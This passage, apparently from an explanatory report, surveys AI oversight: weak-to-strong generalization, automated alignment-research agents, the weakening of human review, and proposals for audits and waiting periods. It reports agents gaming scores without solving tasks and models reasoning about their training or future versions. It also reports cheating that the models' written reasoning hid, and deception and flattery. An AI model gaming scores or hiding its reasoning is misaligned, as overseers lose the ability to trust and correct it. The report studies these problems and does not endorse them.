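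*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports part of this in theory. The student's errors depend on how accurate the overseer is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and too much training on the overseer's labels makes the student worse. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) gives the overseer an easier task, which is to suggest how to improve an answer without having to solve the problem or choose between answers. Training on these critiques, after a filter removed the poor ones, made stronger models better at following instructions and answering difficult science questions.

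In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine Claude agents, which recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The two models in the experiment were small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights.

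According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to get a high score without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

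The agents could progress so quickly because the researchers knew the correct answers and could score every attempt. Someone who oversees a stronger model does not have such answers. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it has a clear measure of success, and that most alignment problems lack one.

### Models that reason about their own training

Oversight also gets harder if a model takes it into account. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* mentions evidence that models sometimes act with later versions in mind, and that some describe those versions as their future selves. A model that acted this way during training could help pass a bad goal on to its successors.

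OpenAI found that by the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about tests and rewards could be so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model might also guess wrongly how it is being graded. For instance, it could recognise a test of its alignment and conclude that the test rewarded obeying every instruction, when the right response was to refuse a dangerous one. A test result may therefore reflect whether the model guessed the grading correctly.

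Researchers notice cheating mainly by reading the reasoning that models write out, but that reasoning does not always reveal it. In some of the runs by Golechha and colleagues, the written reasoning did not mention the cheating that followed. They suspect that a setting that kept the model close to its earlier behaviour caused this, but have not confirmed it.

### More machine help or more people?

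Anthropic expects AI to improve oversight. It argues that there are too few safety researchers to pursue all the promising ideas, and that cheap agents can test so many that quantity may make up for weaker judgement. People could then concentrate on designing good evaluations. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, offers some support. Their agents devised training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, with little loss of general ability, though public tests could already measure all ten.

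The journalist Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that people don't have enough attention to monitor the number of agents AI companies want to put to work. People would end up reading AI-written summaries of experiments that AI designed and ran, and a new report would arrive before they had finished the previous one.

There is evidence that human oversight has begun to weaken. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. In the leading open-source AI projects they studied, the amount of code rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, without being significantly faster on average. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology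 policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers who cannot check the agents' work in time become "rubber stamps".

The two sides are partly talking about different work. Agents have helped most where a test can score the result, while Piper's concern is strongest where only another model can judge it. The companies' record on scored problems is little evidence about work that only a model can judge.

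Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and require those responsible to explain it without AI help, as in an oral exam. If they could not, any release that depended on the research would have to wait. If nobody understood 25% of the work, 17 random audits every three months would have a 99% chance of revealing the problem. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime that makes such understanding a condition for continuing development.

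In November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei described a separate six-week delay to the company's next model as "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, which explains why he wants a law.

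In August, before Amodei proposed the waiting period, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation for its own benefit (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes such fears to the fact that the biggest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to cope with complicated rules, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. This is a stronger objection to licensing or certification than to a waiting period, which would mainly bind the few companies at the frontier. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects instead that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it.

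Enforcement may be the larger problem. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its 14-day rule, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would have access similar to an employee's and would assess training processes as well as finished models. Outsiders could then examine the tasks, rewards and data, which they cannot do by testing a released model. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that evaluators have so far received less access than Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.
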